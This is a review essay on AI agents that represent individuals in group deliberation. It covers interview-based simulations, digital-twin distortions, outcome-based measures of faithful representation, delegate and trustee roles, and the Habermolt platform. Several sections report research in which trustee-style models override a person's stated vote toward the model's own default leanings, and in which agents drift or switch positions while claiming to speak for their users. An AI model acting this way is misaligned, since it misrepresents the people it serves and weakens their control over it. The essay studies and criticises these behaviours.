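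However, participants answered a simpler question after reading a story that GPT-4 had written to make the change look like progress. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, the 2023 report dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. This agreement could be real, or the stories could have persuaded people. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk and call for more research on it. A simple check would be to show half the participants the reverse story, in which a parent who trusted curiosity learns the worth of discipline.

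The word "wiser" also changes what it means to be in the minority. If the resident loses a vote on the charge, she knows that more people wanted it, but placing "Shared streets" above her card in the graph implies that she still has something to learn. She may have good reasons to reject that, especially if few of the people who judged the story have ever started work at five.

### Disputes about facts and interests

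Some disagreements are about facts rather than values. The resident and a supporter of the charge may both care about children's lungs but disagree about whether the charge would clean the air. Traffic data could help settle that question in a way that a story about moral growth could not.

Other disagreements are fundamentally about who wins and who loses. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method can't resolve these, and suggest using a vote or separate models for different groups. They expect such conflicts to appear as cycles in the graph, where A is wiser than B, B than C, and C than A. They found only one small cycle, which they left out of the ranking.

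But a conflict of interest doesn't necessarily produce a cycle. Cleaners and shopkeepers could all agree that "Shared streets" is the wiser value while each group still wants the other to pay for it.

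## Building an agent from a two-hour interview

A values card keeps a few lines of what a person said, but a system can also keep the whole interview and give it to the model each time the agent speaks. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built such agents for 1,052 American adults. The paper is known mainly for its finding that the agents matched people's survey answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

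In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the paper under a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They used the same interviews but a newer model and fewer survey questions, and some of the conclusions changed. They want to let researchers try out surveys and experiments on simulated people, and Park and two co-authors have since founded a company, Simile, that sells this kind of simulation. But an AI representative could work the same way, and the study measures how much a model can learn about one particular person from an interview.

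### Two hours with Isabella

In the summer of 2024, participants talked for about two hours with a voice called Isabella, which introduced itself as an AI. Isabella followed a shortened script from the American Voices Project, in which sociologists interview people across the United States about their lives. Park and colleagues chose other researchers' script so that they could not tailor the questions to their own tests.

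The script has 99 questions, each with a time limit. "Tell me the story of your life" gets a little over ten minutes, political views get about five, and a question about school enrolment gets 15 seconds. After each answer, GPT-4o either asked a follow-up question or moved on. It might ask about a favourite trail if someone mentioned loving nature as a child in New Hampshire, but it went to the next question if someone gave their job as dentist. The model wrote short notes about the person during the interview and worked from these notes and the latest part of the conversation.

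On average, Isabella asked each participant 82 follow-up questions and received about 6,500 words in answers, a hundred times the length of a typical opinion in the Habermas Machine experiments. In a small pilot, agents built from Isabella's transcripts predicted survey answers as well as agents built from interviews by trained humans.

### From the transcript to an answer

Building the agent doesn't require training a model. The prompt contains the full transcript, up to four survey questions, and an instruction to answer "exactly as this person would, based only on what you can infer about them". In 2024, GPT-4o also used notes it had written about each person from the viewpoint of different social sciences. In the revised study, Claude Opus 5.5 uses only the transcript.

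After the interview, participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), filled in a personality questionnaire, played five games for money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Some GSS questions, such as whether the person was married, had a near-copy in the interview, so the model could have looked up the answer. Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 of the 177 survey questions for this reason. They also built agents from people's survey answers instead of their interviews, and left the answers that the model had to predict out of the prompts.

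### Half the distance

The table shows how often each method picked the same option as the person on the remaining 150 GSS questions. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy | As a share of the retest figure | Share of the distance from the most common answer to the retest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
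| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| A model trained on participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing the interview's 69.4% by the retest figure of 79.5% gives 87%, the successor to the well-known 85%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the most common answer gets 75% on the same measure without any information about the individual. Before dividing by the retest figure, guessing scores 59.3%, so the interview gains 10.1 of a possible 20.2 points, or half.

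Agents given only demographic details or a short self-description are barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Those given a paragraph in which people introduced themselves as they might to a stranger scored 59.7%. A two-hour interview clearly provides the model with useful information that a profile lacks.

Agents built from two-hour interviews are no more accurate than agents built from questionnaires. In 2024 Park and colleagues reported that interview-based agents predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers on a retest, compared with 76% for survey-based agents. They concluded that interviews were the better way to inform a model about a person. But the survey-based agents in that study could not see any answers from the same category as the question they had to predict. The revised study withholds only the answers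 being predicted, and the advantage disappears, even when GPT-4o makes the predictions. The questionnaires typically took less than an hour to fill in, under half the time of the interviews. Interviews and surveys do contain partly different information, since agents given both are about three points more accurate than agents given either alone.

The second-to-last row shows a smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on participants' answers, with both interviews and surveys as input. Decision trees, which are much simpler, were right 72.6% of the time when trained on about 840 other people's answers to a question and given the person's remaining survey answers. With only 200 other people's answers they reached 69.8%, slightly more than the interview. Asking a few hundred people is therefore a good alternative to interviews for a standing list of survey questions. But in a discussion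 about the driving charge, another agent may propose a monthly cap that nobody has voted on yet. A model with a transcript could still predict the person's response to it, but decision trees couldn't, because there are no answers to train them on.

### What the retest figure can show

Test-retest agreement is a fair baseline for agents, but it is not an upper limit.

Suppose a woman has an 80% chance of answering "agree" each time she is asked a certain question. The probability that she gives the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. An agent that always says "agree" would match her 80% of the time, so it would predict her answer better than her own previous answer does. An agent that only matches her as often as she matches herself may therefore still have missed something about her, and the interview may provide less than half of the improvement in accuracy that a perfect agent could.

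The figure also depends on the gap between the two surveys. After two weeks, some people remember what they ticked. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency with estimates from the GSS's own repeat interviews, which are two years apart, and found it higher on 108 of 131 questions. They take this as a sign that the benchmark is not too lenient. A representative that speaks for someone a year after the interview would face a different test, because the person may have changed her mind.

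When the researchers scored the agents against the answers people gave two weeks later, the interview-based agents' scores fell from 69.4% to 68.5% and the survey-based agents' scores fell from 69.3% to 67.7%. The survey-based agents probably lost more because the answers a person gives in a single sitting are all influenced by whatever is on their mind that day, and the agents had picked up some of that influence.

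Agents also answer more consistently than the people they imitate. Park and colleagues ran the interview-based agents of 200 participants twice and got the same GSS answer 96% of the time, while the participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time. If the resident wavers between accepting the charge with an exemption and rejecting it, her agent will probably give one of those positions every time, and the other agents would treat her view as firm.

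### Where the right answers come from

To find out what the model based its predictions on, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and label whether each one revealed the person's answer to each survey question. It labeled about 10% of the answers as stated in the transcript and another 31% as implied. For example, one participant said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", which implies that she has no supervisor at work. The same model made the predictions and the labels, so the labels are only a rough guide.

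The transcripts stated or implied the answer to about 70% of the questions about facts, behaviour and how people describe themselves, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. Just 2% of the political answers were stated outright. Accuracy followed the same pattern, with interviews doing better than surveys on background, work and religion but worse on attitudes.

When a political answer isn't in the transcript, the model has to infer it from something else. One participant called herself "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", and the labelling model treated this as implying her view of the death penalty. That inference will be right for most people who talk like this, but stereotypes work the same way. The model is likely to be wrong about a person whose opinion on one issue departs from her general outlook, and she may have the most to add to a discussion.

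The interviews still helped a little on questions labeled as having no basis for an answer, where the interview-based agents were 5 points more accurate than the demographic ones. Su and colleagues found no gain from their interviews on dilemmas. One likely reason for the difference is that many GSS questions are about people's circumstances, which a life story covers well.

### A fifth of the transcript, or a summary

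Two hours is a lot to ask of every resident, so a shorter interview would be useful if the agent stayed accurate. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the equivalent of 96 minutes, the agents' accuracy on the GSS fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. With the remaining fifth, the agents kept about three quarters of the full interview's gain in accuracy over predicting the most common answer.

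The result shows that much of a long transcript is redundant, at least for answering survey questions, but a 24-minute interview would not necessarily do nearly as well. A random fifth of a long conversation still touches on family, work, health, money and politics, and it includes answers to follow-up questions that depended on what the person had said earlier. The first 24 minutes of the script would mostly cover the person's childhood and family.

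The researchers also had a model turn each transcript into bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the person's way of speaking. Agents that used these summaries scored 68.7%, keeping over 90% of the gain. A person's exact words add little to predictions of which box she ticks, but they could matter much more to an agent that has to speak for her. "Could probably live with it" and "would support it" may lead to the same tick on a form but to different behaviour in a negotiation.

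Summaries do protect privacy better. Isabella's script includes questions about arrests, depression, drinking, debts and date of birth, and the agent's prompt contains all the answers. Park and colleagues spent more than six months working with their university's ethics board on the consent procedure, and told participants that complete anonymity would be hard to achieve. They have not released the interviews. An agent that talks to other people's agents would be a greater risk, since it might reveal any of these answers in an argument. A bullet-point summary that leaves out everything unrelated to the issue would reduce the risk, and it seems that little accuracy would be lost.

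### Games with real money

The interviews did not help predict what people do when money is at stake. In one game, participants got $5 and decided how much to give to a stranger. In another, each of four players could put up to $4 into a pot, which the organisers doubled and split equally among them.

Park and colleagues put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the predictions were off. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The interview-based agents had the same error, compared with 0.27 for the demographic agents and 0.29 for agents given both interviews and survey answers. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. The agents' predictions leaned too far towards the choice that earns the most money, and giving them more information about the person did not correct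 this.

The transcripts gave the model little evidence of how each person would play. Claude Opus 5.5 looked for such evidence and found it in about 5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act on either under particular incentives.

Deliberation is like a money game in that an agent often has to decide how much its person would give up for others. The resident might accept a £3 charge for shift workers if it paid for cleaner air near schools. If her agent assumes that she wants to pay as little as possible, it will turn down that compromise.

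### Agents with tidier opinions than people

Simulations of particular people have drawn much criticism. *Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) reports five systematic distortions in "digital twins", models that answer as specific individuals. Park and colleagues repeated several of the paper's tests on their own agents.

One test compares how often an agent gives the same answer as its person with how often it gives the same answer as a model that has no information about the person. The demographic agents matched the person 61% of the time and the uninformed model 75% of the time, which confirms the criticism. Agents given both interviews and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the uninformed model 64% of the time.

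Another test compares the agent's answers with the person's and with those of a model given only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Agents based on people's short self-descriptions were 15.6 points closer to the demographic model's answers than to the person's. Even with a two-hour interview transcript and around 200 survey answers, agents were only 3.6 points closer to the person than to the demographic model.

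Other distortions appear only in the whole group of agents.

| | Demographic agents | Agents with interviews and surveys | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, with participants set to 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between answers to two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The agents' answers vary too little, and their opinions are too consistent with one another. Knowing whether a real American is liberal or conservative helps only a little in guessing what they think about a particular issue, but it helps a lot more with the agents. Across eight such measures, interviews alone removed a median of 42% of the distortion in the demographic agents, interviews and surveys together removed 53.5%, and training a model on participants' answers removed 69%.

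An agent can therefore be right about most of a person's answers and still contribute to a false picture of the public. If a city gave every resident such an agent, the agents would start the discussion with less varied views than the residents hold. Opponents of the charge would look more uniformly conservative than they are. The resident opposes the charge and also worries about the air outside the school, but the agents tend to assign those views to different people.

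The revised study also withdraws the 2024 version's fairness claim, which was that interviews reduced differences in accuracy among political groups and among racial groups. With the newer model, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 6.9 points with interviews and 7.9 with demographics, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between racial groups was larger with interviews, at 3.6 points compared with 1.8. People's own consistency over two weeks differed between racial groups by 3.7 points, so the model may not be the cause. The study has the least evidence on people with little schooling, because only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, compared with the recruiters' target of 10.6%.

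### What a matching answer leaves out

All of these scores compare one ticked option with another. An agent would get full marks for "oppose" even if it had the resident's reasons wrong. The mistake wouldn't show in a survey, but it would matter once the agent had to argue for her.

The scoring also gives each of the 150 questions the same weight, while a person in a discussion chooses what to talk about. She might care about only three of her 150 opinions. An agent that knows all of them but not which three matter to her could spend its turns on the others.

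The experiments come closest to testing how agents react to something new. In one, people read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medication, either on purpose or by accident. They then chose what to do next, and those who read the deliberate version more often chose to say how much blame and punishment the employee deserved. The effect size was 0.41 among participants and 0.93 among the interview-based agents. Across the five experiments, these agents overstated the effects by a median factor of 5.2, compared with 8.2 for the demographic agents.

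The excess is partly because the agents' answers within each group are too similar, and none of the experiments involved an argument about policy. But it still suggests a risk for delegated deliberation. When another agent points out that the charge would pay for a night bus, the resident's agent may change its position much more readily than she would, and so may everyone else's. The agents could then reach an agreement that the residents would not. Researchers could easily test this directly by interviewing people about an issue, showing them and their agents the same new argument, and comparing how much each changes position.

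### Letting voters hear the interviews

Two studies from 2026 apply the same kind of interviewer to policy questions. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) adapted Isabella's software for 45-minute voice interviews with 90 working Americans. The interviewer asked about the person's life, then about the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether companies should prefer domestic applicants. On each topic it asked for opinions and experiences.

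GPT-4.1 read each transcript and estimated how strongly the person would support a given proposal, from 0 to 100. These estimates were 82% accurate on average when compared with the positions people had stated in an earlier survey. This figure isn't comparable to the 69.4% on the GSS, because the interviewer had asked people about these very topics, so the model could often find the answer in the transcript. The GSS also offers more options on many questions, which makes a lucky guess less likely. The 82% should also be judged against a baseline. If three quarters of the interviewees opposed a $30 minimum wage, a model that always guessed "oppose" would pick the right side 75% of the time.

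The software then placed each interviewee on a chart as a small figure with a pseudonym, positioned by estimated support. Clicking a figure played clips of the person's own voice. Interviewees could also see their own position, check which excerpts others would hear, and say if they disagreed with the estimate.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether hearing others makes people accept a decision they voted against, which political scientists call losers' consent. Their experiment had 181 participants in four groups. Some had given an interview and some had not, and about half of each saw the chart. Everyone voted on the three proposals, then read on the screen that the decision had gone the other way, regardless of how they had voted.

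Among people who had not been interviewed, those who saw the chart trusted the decision 0.71 standard deviations more than those who did not. They also reported a better understanding of how the group had reached it, by 0.77 standard deviations. Their views on the proposals hardly changed, and they were no more curious about the other participants or willing to talk to them. The interview alone made people feel 0.51 standard deviations more heard but had no significant effect on most other measures.

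Combining the interview with the chart worked less well than one might expect. Among people who had given an interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took the defeat harder. If so, this is a problem for AI representatives, because everyone who has one will have been interviewed first. But the evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers recruited the people without interviews separately, a week later, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

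The gain in trust also needs careful reading because the decisions were not real. The software had selected interviewees whose average support matched the announced result, so that the chart would fit it. One participant suspected that the percentages were invented, but concluded that the profiles were genuine after hearing a clip of themselves. The profiles were genuine, but the selection had produced the majority they seemed to show. Real voices can make people trust a result without making it more accurate, and an organiser could use the same display to win acceptance for a decision that most people opposed.

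### Drafting a policy against predicted votes

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses what appear to be the same 90 interviews to teach people how to find a consensus. A user writes a policy on the minimum wage or on hiring, and GPT-4.1 predicts from each transcript how far that person would support it. Figures representing the interviewees then line up on the screen by predicted support. The user can click on a figure to hear the reasons for its position, then revise the policy and see how the figures move. For example, letting the rules vary by state might win over several opponents of a higher minimum wage.

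Ravi and colleagues tried this with 44 university students and offered $50 to those whose policies got the most predicted support. One group had the full version, while the other saw how support changed but could not find out who the interviewees were or hear their reasons. Students with the full version reported being better at seeing other people's perspectives, and their final texts did more to acknowledge multiple viewpoints. The sample was small and the first result is self-reported, but the second is based on the texts.

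This is a promising way to practise, but it has two weaknesses as a way to represent the 90 interviewees. First, the 82% accuracy applies to positions they had stated themselves on the original questions. Nobody asked them about the policies the students wrote, so we don't know whether the opponents who changed position in the simulation would have done so in reality. Second, users who repeatedly revise a text to raise its predicted support will tend to end up with wording for which the model overestimates support.

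The other weakness is in the audio clips. After predicting a person's position, GPT-4.1 picks out the parts of the interview that support the prediction and joins them into a clip of 60 to 90 seconds. If the prediction is wrong, listeners hear the person seem to argue for a position she doesn't hold. In the resident's case, the software might predict that she wants to scrap the charge and play her account of the five o'clock shift, but leave out the sentence in which she says she could live with an exemption. The clip would misrepresent her using only her own words. Sending the interviewees the best-scoring policies and the clips, then asking them to vote, would test both the predictions and the editing.

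## What counts as representing someone faithfully

Most of the checks so far compare an agent's answers with the person's own. Jarrett and colleagues (Google DeepMind, 2023) look at the group's decision instead. On their definition, an agent represents someone well if the decision is equally good for the participants when the agent takes that person's place.

### Replacing people without changing the outcome

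Their formal model consists of people, a decision mechanism and an outcome. Each person has preferences about the outcome and a way of behaving, meaning what she would write or do at each stage. The mechanism could be a vote on the driving charge or a mediator that drafts a group statement. It uses everyone's contributions to produce each next stage and finally the outcome. A payoff function measures how much each person likes the outcome.

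The simplest standard would be an agent that behaves exactly like the person. Jarrett and colleagues think this asks for too much, because an agent doesn't need to copy her spelling mistakes if they have no effect on the result. They also think that comparing contributions one at a time misses something, because small errors can build up over several rounds. They therefore compare what people can expect at the end:

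representation gap = max D(expected payoffs with the people, expected payoffs with the agents)

D measures the difference between the two sets of payoffs. The maximum is over all the mechanisms and payoff functions under consideration, so the gap is the worst-case difference. If the gap is 0, replacing people with agents leaves everyone as well off as before, on average.

### Critiques written by a model

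Jarrett and colleagues tested agents as substitutes for people in the procedure behind the Habermas Machine, but only at the stage where people criticise the draft statement. Each agent's prompt contained the draft, the person's opinion on the question, and what that person had written about other questions.

The data came from 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK. The team further trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 1,332 of these discussions to make them more likely to produce the critiques participants had written. It tested them on the other 330 discussions, whose participants and questions the models had not seen, and compared them with the same two models without the extra training.

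Extra training and larger size both led the model to assign higher probability to people's real critiques. Including what a person had written about other questions helped a lot, and adding demographic details to that made almost no difference. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that too severe a tax would drive rich people away. The small trained model's critique said only that it agreed and that the statement captured the nuances well. The large model's critique also expressed agreement but included the warning. The warning probably came from the participant's opinion, since the real critique begins by repeating a point made "earlier".

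To measure the effect on the outcome, the team gave the agents' critiques to the mediator and had a scoring model predict how much the people the agents replaced would agree with the revised statement. Predicted agreement fell significantly with the untrained agents, but little or not at all with the trained ones. Another model, PaLM 2, compared the revised statements with those based on real critiques. When agents wrote all the critiques, the small untrained model scored 30% below the best possible score. When an agent wrote only one critique, its score was 13% below, and all the agents did about equally well.

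The 13% is less reassuring than it looks. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest, so a bad agent may do little damage because its critique has little influence. The person it replaced might have had just as little. The team also accepts that the most solid test of a representative is whether people endorse it, but they did not ask participants this in the experiment.

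### A flipped vote

Suppose three residents decide on the driving charge by simple majority. Two vote yes. The third would have voted no, but her agent votes yes. The charge passes by 3 to 0 instead of 2 to 1, so everyone's payoff is the same and the representation gap is 0, even though the agent said the opposite of what she thinks.

The definition can detect this error if it covers more than one mechanism. Under a unanimity rule, the agent fails because its yes allows a charge that her no would have blocked. But the experiment used only one mechanism, and a city would probably do the same.

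Larger groups make the test easier to pass. If the other two residents are each equally likely to vote either way, her vote decides the result half the time. With 100 other voters, it decides the result only 8% of the time. An agent that always voted against her wishes would leave the outcome unchanged the other 92% of the time.

Errors can also cancel out when agents replace several people at once. If one agent turns a no into a yes and another turns a yes into a no, the totals stay the same, so the outcome doesn't change under any rule that only counts votes, even one that requires unanimity. To detect these errors, researchers would have to replace one person at a time and vary how the others vote.

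Outcome equivalence makes sense for Jarrett and colleagues' purpose, which is to simulate discussions so that designers can improve a decision procedure before real people use it. They do not advocate agents as substitutes for human accountability. A designer comparing procedures mainly needs the right outcomes, but the resident also cares about what her agent says in her name. Even if the charge passes, the city can see from her recorded no that a former cleaner objected, and it may remember this when it reviews the charge.

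Several stricter criteria would catch the flipped vote, but they need more data from her.

| Criterion | Data needed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome stays the same however the others vote and under several rules | Her own vote, or in a written discussion her replies to many different drafts | The agent votes correctly but gives the wrong reasons |
| The agent's vote or text matches hers | Her answer to the same question, hidden from the agent | She might have answered differently on another day |
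| The agent votes as she would and gives her reasons | Her vote and her own explanation, plus someone to compare it with the agent's | The person or model comparing them misjudges the match |
| She endorses what the agent said and how it voted | Her time to read it, ideally next to alternatives | She approves too easily |

An agent that speaks for a real person should at least vote as that person would. This is easy to check on a sample of questions, and an agent that votes differently has failed regardless of the outcome.

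### Delegates and trustees

These criteria all assume that a good representative does what the person would do or approve of. In his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Edmund Burke told the voters who had just elected him to Parliament that he would not always do so. Bristol's other new member had said that voters' instructions should bind their representatives. Burke answered that a representative owes voters "not his industry only, but his judgement". He argued that binding instructions would settle a question before it was discussed, and that the people settling it might be 300 miles from those who heard the arguments. Voters disliked how he used his independence, and he withdrew from the 1780 election because he could not win.

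The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who follow voters' expressed preferences, from trustees, who follow their own judgment. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in 1967 that both views are partly right. A representative who only carries messages isn't really acting, but if he ignores the voters, they aren't acting through him. She thinks he should promote their interests in a way that responds to their wishes, so that they do not object to what he does in their name.

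Andrew Rehfeld pointed out that the distinction between delegates and trustees mixes up three things: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement the representative uses, and how much the representative responds to the threat of losing the position. Burke used his own judgement to pursue the good of the whole nation. An AI trustee could also use its own judgement but aim only at the resident's good. Because it does not face elections, the resident also needs some way to correct or dismiss it.

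### One hundred invented voters

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles in four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The voters were 100 fictional Americans whose biographies GPT-4o wrote. They voted on ten contested policies, such as increasing immigration and raising the minimum wage, and on five questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation.

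As a delegate, a model read a biography and predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for her in the short and the long term. If w is the weight on the long term, then

value of an option = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

and the trustee votes for the option with the higher value. In a second version, the model scored six periods of five years and gave the later ones less weight.

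One invented voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude gave her scores of 55 and 70 if universal healthcare passed and 75 and 50 if it failed. A yes vote is therefore worth 55 + 15w and a no vote is worth 75 − 25w, so the trustee votes yes when w is above 0.5. As a delegate, the same model predicted that she would vote no.

Another Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. The delegate predicted that she would vote no on a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. When GPT-4o scored how each vote would benefit her, it gave 85 and 90 for a yes and 50 and 40 for a no. Yes scores higher however the short and long term are weighted, so looking further ahead makes no difference. The vote changed because the model had to judge what would benefit her instead of what she would choose, and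 its explanation mentioned only money and security.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own vote, without a biography. These default votes tended to be liberal on contested policies. Delegates agreed with their model's default 57 to 65% of the time, and trustees that gave most weight to the long term agreed with it 72 to 83% of the time. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change varied widely across the invented voters.

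| Invented voters | Delegate agrees with model's default | Long-term trustee agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On the five questions where experts agree, trustees mostly moved closer to the experts' views. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

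### Where the model's leanings enter

Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions where experts agree and more biased ones where they don't. But the models' default votes matched the expert view on almost every consensus question, so a shift towards those defaults could explain both results. To separate knowledge from bias, researchers would need questions on which a model's default vote differs from the expert view.

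The trustee's scores also depend on the question's wording. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted yes for all the invented voters when the proposal was to allow genetically modified food, and for 97% of them when the proposal was to ban it. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 100% and 86%. These were the two smaller models, and newer ones may be more consistent, but such scores cannot measure what is good for anyone.

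Delegates have leanings too, because a model has to guess each person's vote from a biography. Agreement was 19% among Republicans and 92% among Democrats, which suggests that the model relied heavily on party. Park and colleagues found that real people are less predictable than that. Some of the apparent Republican shift may therefore come from delegates that were too partisan to begin with. Nobody can tell how much, because the voters are invented and can't be asked how they would have voted or whether they would welcome a trustee.

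The comparison still gives a good reason to be wary of trustees. If a delegate wrongly predicts the resident's view, she can show the mistake by stating what she thinks. But if a trustee says that the driving charge is good for her in the long run, her disagreement doesn't show that it is wrong, because its job is to overrule her when she is mistaken. A city that gave everyone the same trustee would also hand much of the decision to the company that trained the model. Fulay and colleagues want any such role made explicit to users. For a contested matter like the driving charge, the agent should be a delegate unless the resident has asked for something else.

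### An argument she never heard

Even a delegate needs a rule for responding to new arguments. Suppose another agent shows that the charge would pay for a bus at 4.15, before the cleaners' shift, and the resident has never heard of this plan. Her agent could keep defending her current position, change it as it predicts she would, or go back and ask her. Anthis and colleagues gave participants a version of this choice, asking whether an agent should "maintain and defend" their opinions or "learn and adapt" them.

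The best argument for the agent keeping to her stated position is that she has approved no other. Doing so also protects her from an agent that changes position for bad reasons, which seems to happen often. Jang and colleagues put six agents in a discussion, three on each side, and found that 35 to 50% switched sides within three rounds. But in five of the six models tested, the groups ended up in nearly the same place when each agent could see only its own earlier contributions, so those agents had moved a lot without seeing anyone else's arguments. Restating an agent's starting position in one line sharply reduced the movement in all six models.

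Whether agents changed their position also depended on who they were told had made an argument. Jang and colleagues gave agents the same argument against their position but varied its stated source. When they attributed it to the agent's own previous turn, 81 to 93% switched. Fewer switched when they attributed it to another participant than when they gave no source. An agent's change of position in a discussion therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it heard a good argument.

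The team also simulated a real deliberative poll from 2017 on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, support for finishing them barely changed over the three-day session, from 59.3% to 59.2%. In the simulations, support changed by up to 18 points, and all six models ended with a majority for stopping. Besides the topic, each agent had only five facts about the person it represented, so agents built from interviews might do better. In the real poll, people may also have switched in opposite directions, leaving the total almost unchanged.

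The main drawback of an agent never moving from a person's stated position is the one Burke described. If every agent does this, the positions are fixed before the discussion starts, and the city could just count them. In the resident's case, an agent that keeps opposing the charge also abandons her reason for opposing it. If the record includes her condition about early shifts, her agent can support the bus without changing anything she said. The record still wouldn't show whether she would accept a bus that takes an hour or a wait alone in the dark.

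### Predicting a change of mind

An agent that changes its position as she would can use what others know, and it gives her reasons more weight than her exact words. If she opposed the charge only because there was no bus, she would probably be annoyed if her agent helped defeat a plan that included one. Elected politicians do something similar in what Jane Mansbridge calls "anticipatory representation". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, they focus on what voters will reward at the next election, regardless of what they promised at the last one. Voters can then remove those who guess wrong.

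Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built a tool that makes such predictions open to inspection. It extracts the arguments from each message, gives each a strength s between 0 and 1, and adds them to the person's starting position:

new position = a × starting position + Σ ±ln(1 + u × s)

Negative positions mean opposition, and 0 is neutral. Arguments for the proposal count as positive and arguments against it as negative. The parameter *a* controls how firmly the person holds to her first view, and *u* controls how much new arguments move her.

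Suppose the resident starts at −1.5, a is 1, and she hears only arguments for the charge, each with a strength of 0.8. If u is 1, each argument adds 0.59 and the third makes her a mild supporter. If u is 0.2, each adds 0.15 and it takes eleven. Whoever chooses u therefore strongly influences when she changes sides. The formula also gives the argument about the bus the same weight as any other argument of that strength, even though the bus answers her main objection.

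Yang and colleagues replayed the discussions of 2,495 real people, using their first opinions and the messages they received to predict their final opinions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error was 0.466, only about 5% lower than the 0.489 error from assuming that nobody changed their mind. More than half of the participants had not changed their opinions, 542 had moved in the direction of the arguments they received, and 400 had moved against them.

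For the 542 who changed their minds, a high value of u cut the error from 0.718 to 0.395. But the researchers could pick that value only because they already knew who had changed their minds, and an agent in a live discussion would not know this. These were short online exchanges, and people in a citizens' assembly may respond more to arguments. Until there is evidence that they do, it is reasonable to expect that an agent that updates on its own will often report a change of mind that never happened. The agent is also likely to drift towards the model's view while claiming to follow the view of the person it represents, so a delegate allowed to update can end up acting as a trustee.

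### Going back to ask

Asking the user has the strongest claim to be faithful, because only the user can give the answer. Low and colleagues say that agents in delegated deliberation "do not hold perspectives of their own" and serve only to bring the user's perspective into the system. If so, an agent has no view to revise until the user changes her mind. Asking also fits what Mansbridge calls deliberative accountability, in which representatives and the people they represent question each other to find out whether they still agree.

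The main drawback is that this takes up her attention, which the agent was supposed to save. If it reports every new argument, she might as well attend the discussion. A question can also steer her, for example if it describes the bus and leaves out the fare. Some residents will answer within minutes, while others are asleep before an early shift. If the discussion doesn't wait for them, the positions of the people the charge would hit hardest are the most likely to be out of date.

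The agent can reduce these drawbacks by asking only when an argument bears on a reason or condition she gave and her answer could change what it does next. Out of 20 new arguments, perhaps two would qualify. Its message about the bus could give the proposed time and route, what is still uncertain, and the best objection another agent has raised, next to her words from the interview. Meanwhile, the agent can tell the other agents that the bus might meet her objection, if it makes clear that this is a guess. If she hasn't replied by the time of the vote, it should vote as she last instructed and record that she didn't answer the question about the bus.

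## Habermolt: agents with a lasting memory of their user

Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues describe, gives each user an agent that remembers what it has learned about her and can join new discussions while she is doing something else. The platform also provides a way for the agent to reach her and a record she can correct, both of which the agent needs to check back with her. By May 2026, Habermolt had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent. Early topics included AI adoption and whether democracy was a mistake. The launch announcement also suggested that friends use the platform privately to decide where to have dinner.

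### From a chat to an opinion

A user starts by chatting with her agent, which is instructed to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and avoid interrogating her. When she mentions something meaningful about her values, the agent adds it to a free-text document that serves as its memory. This memory differs from an interview about a single issue because the agent writes much of it before anyone knows which questions it will be used to answer.

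The agent decides what to save about its user, and its questions affect the views the user expresses. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys) gives the example of a deliberation on banning social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

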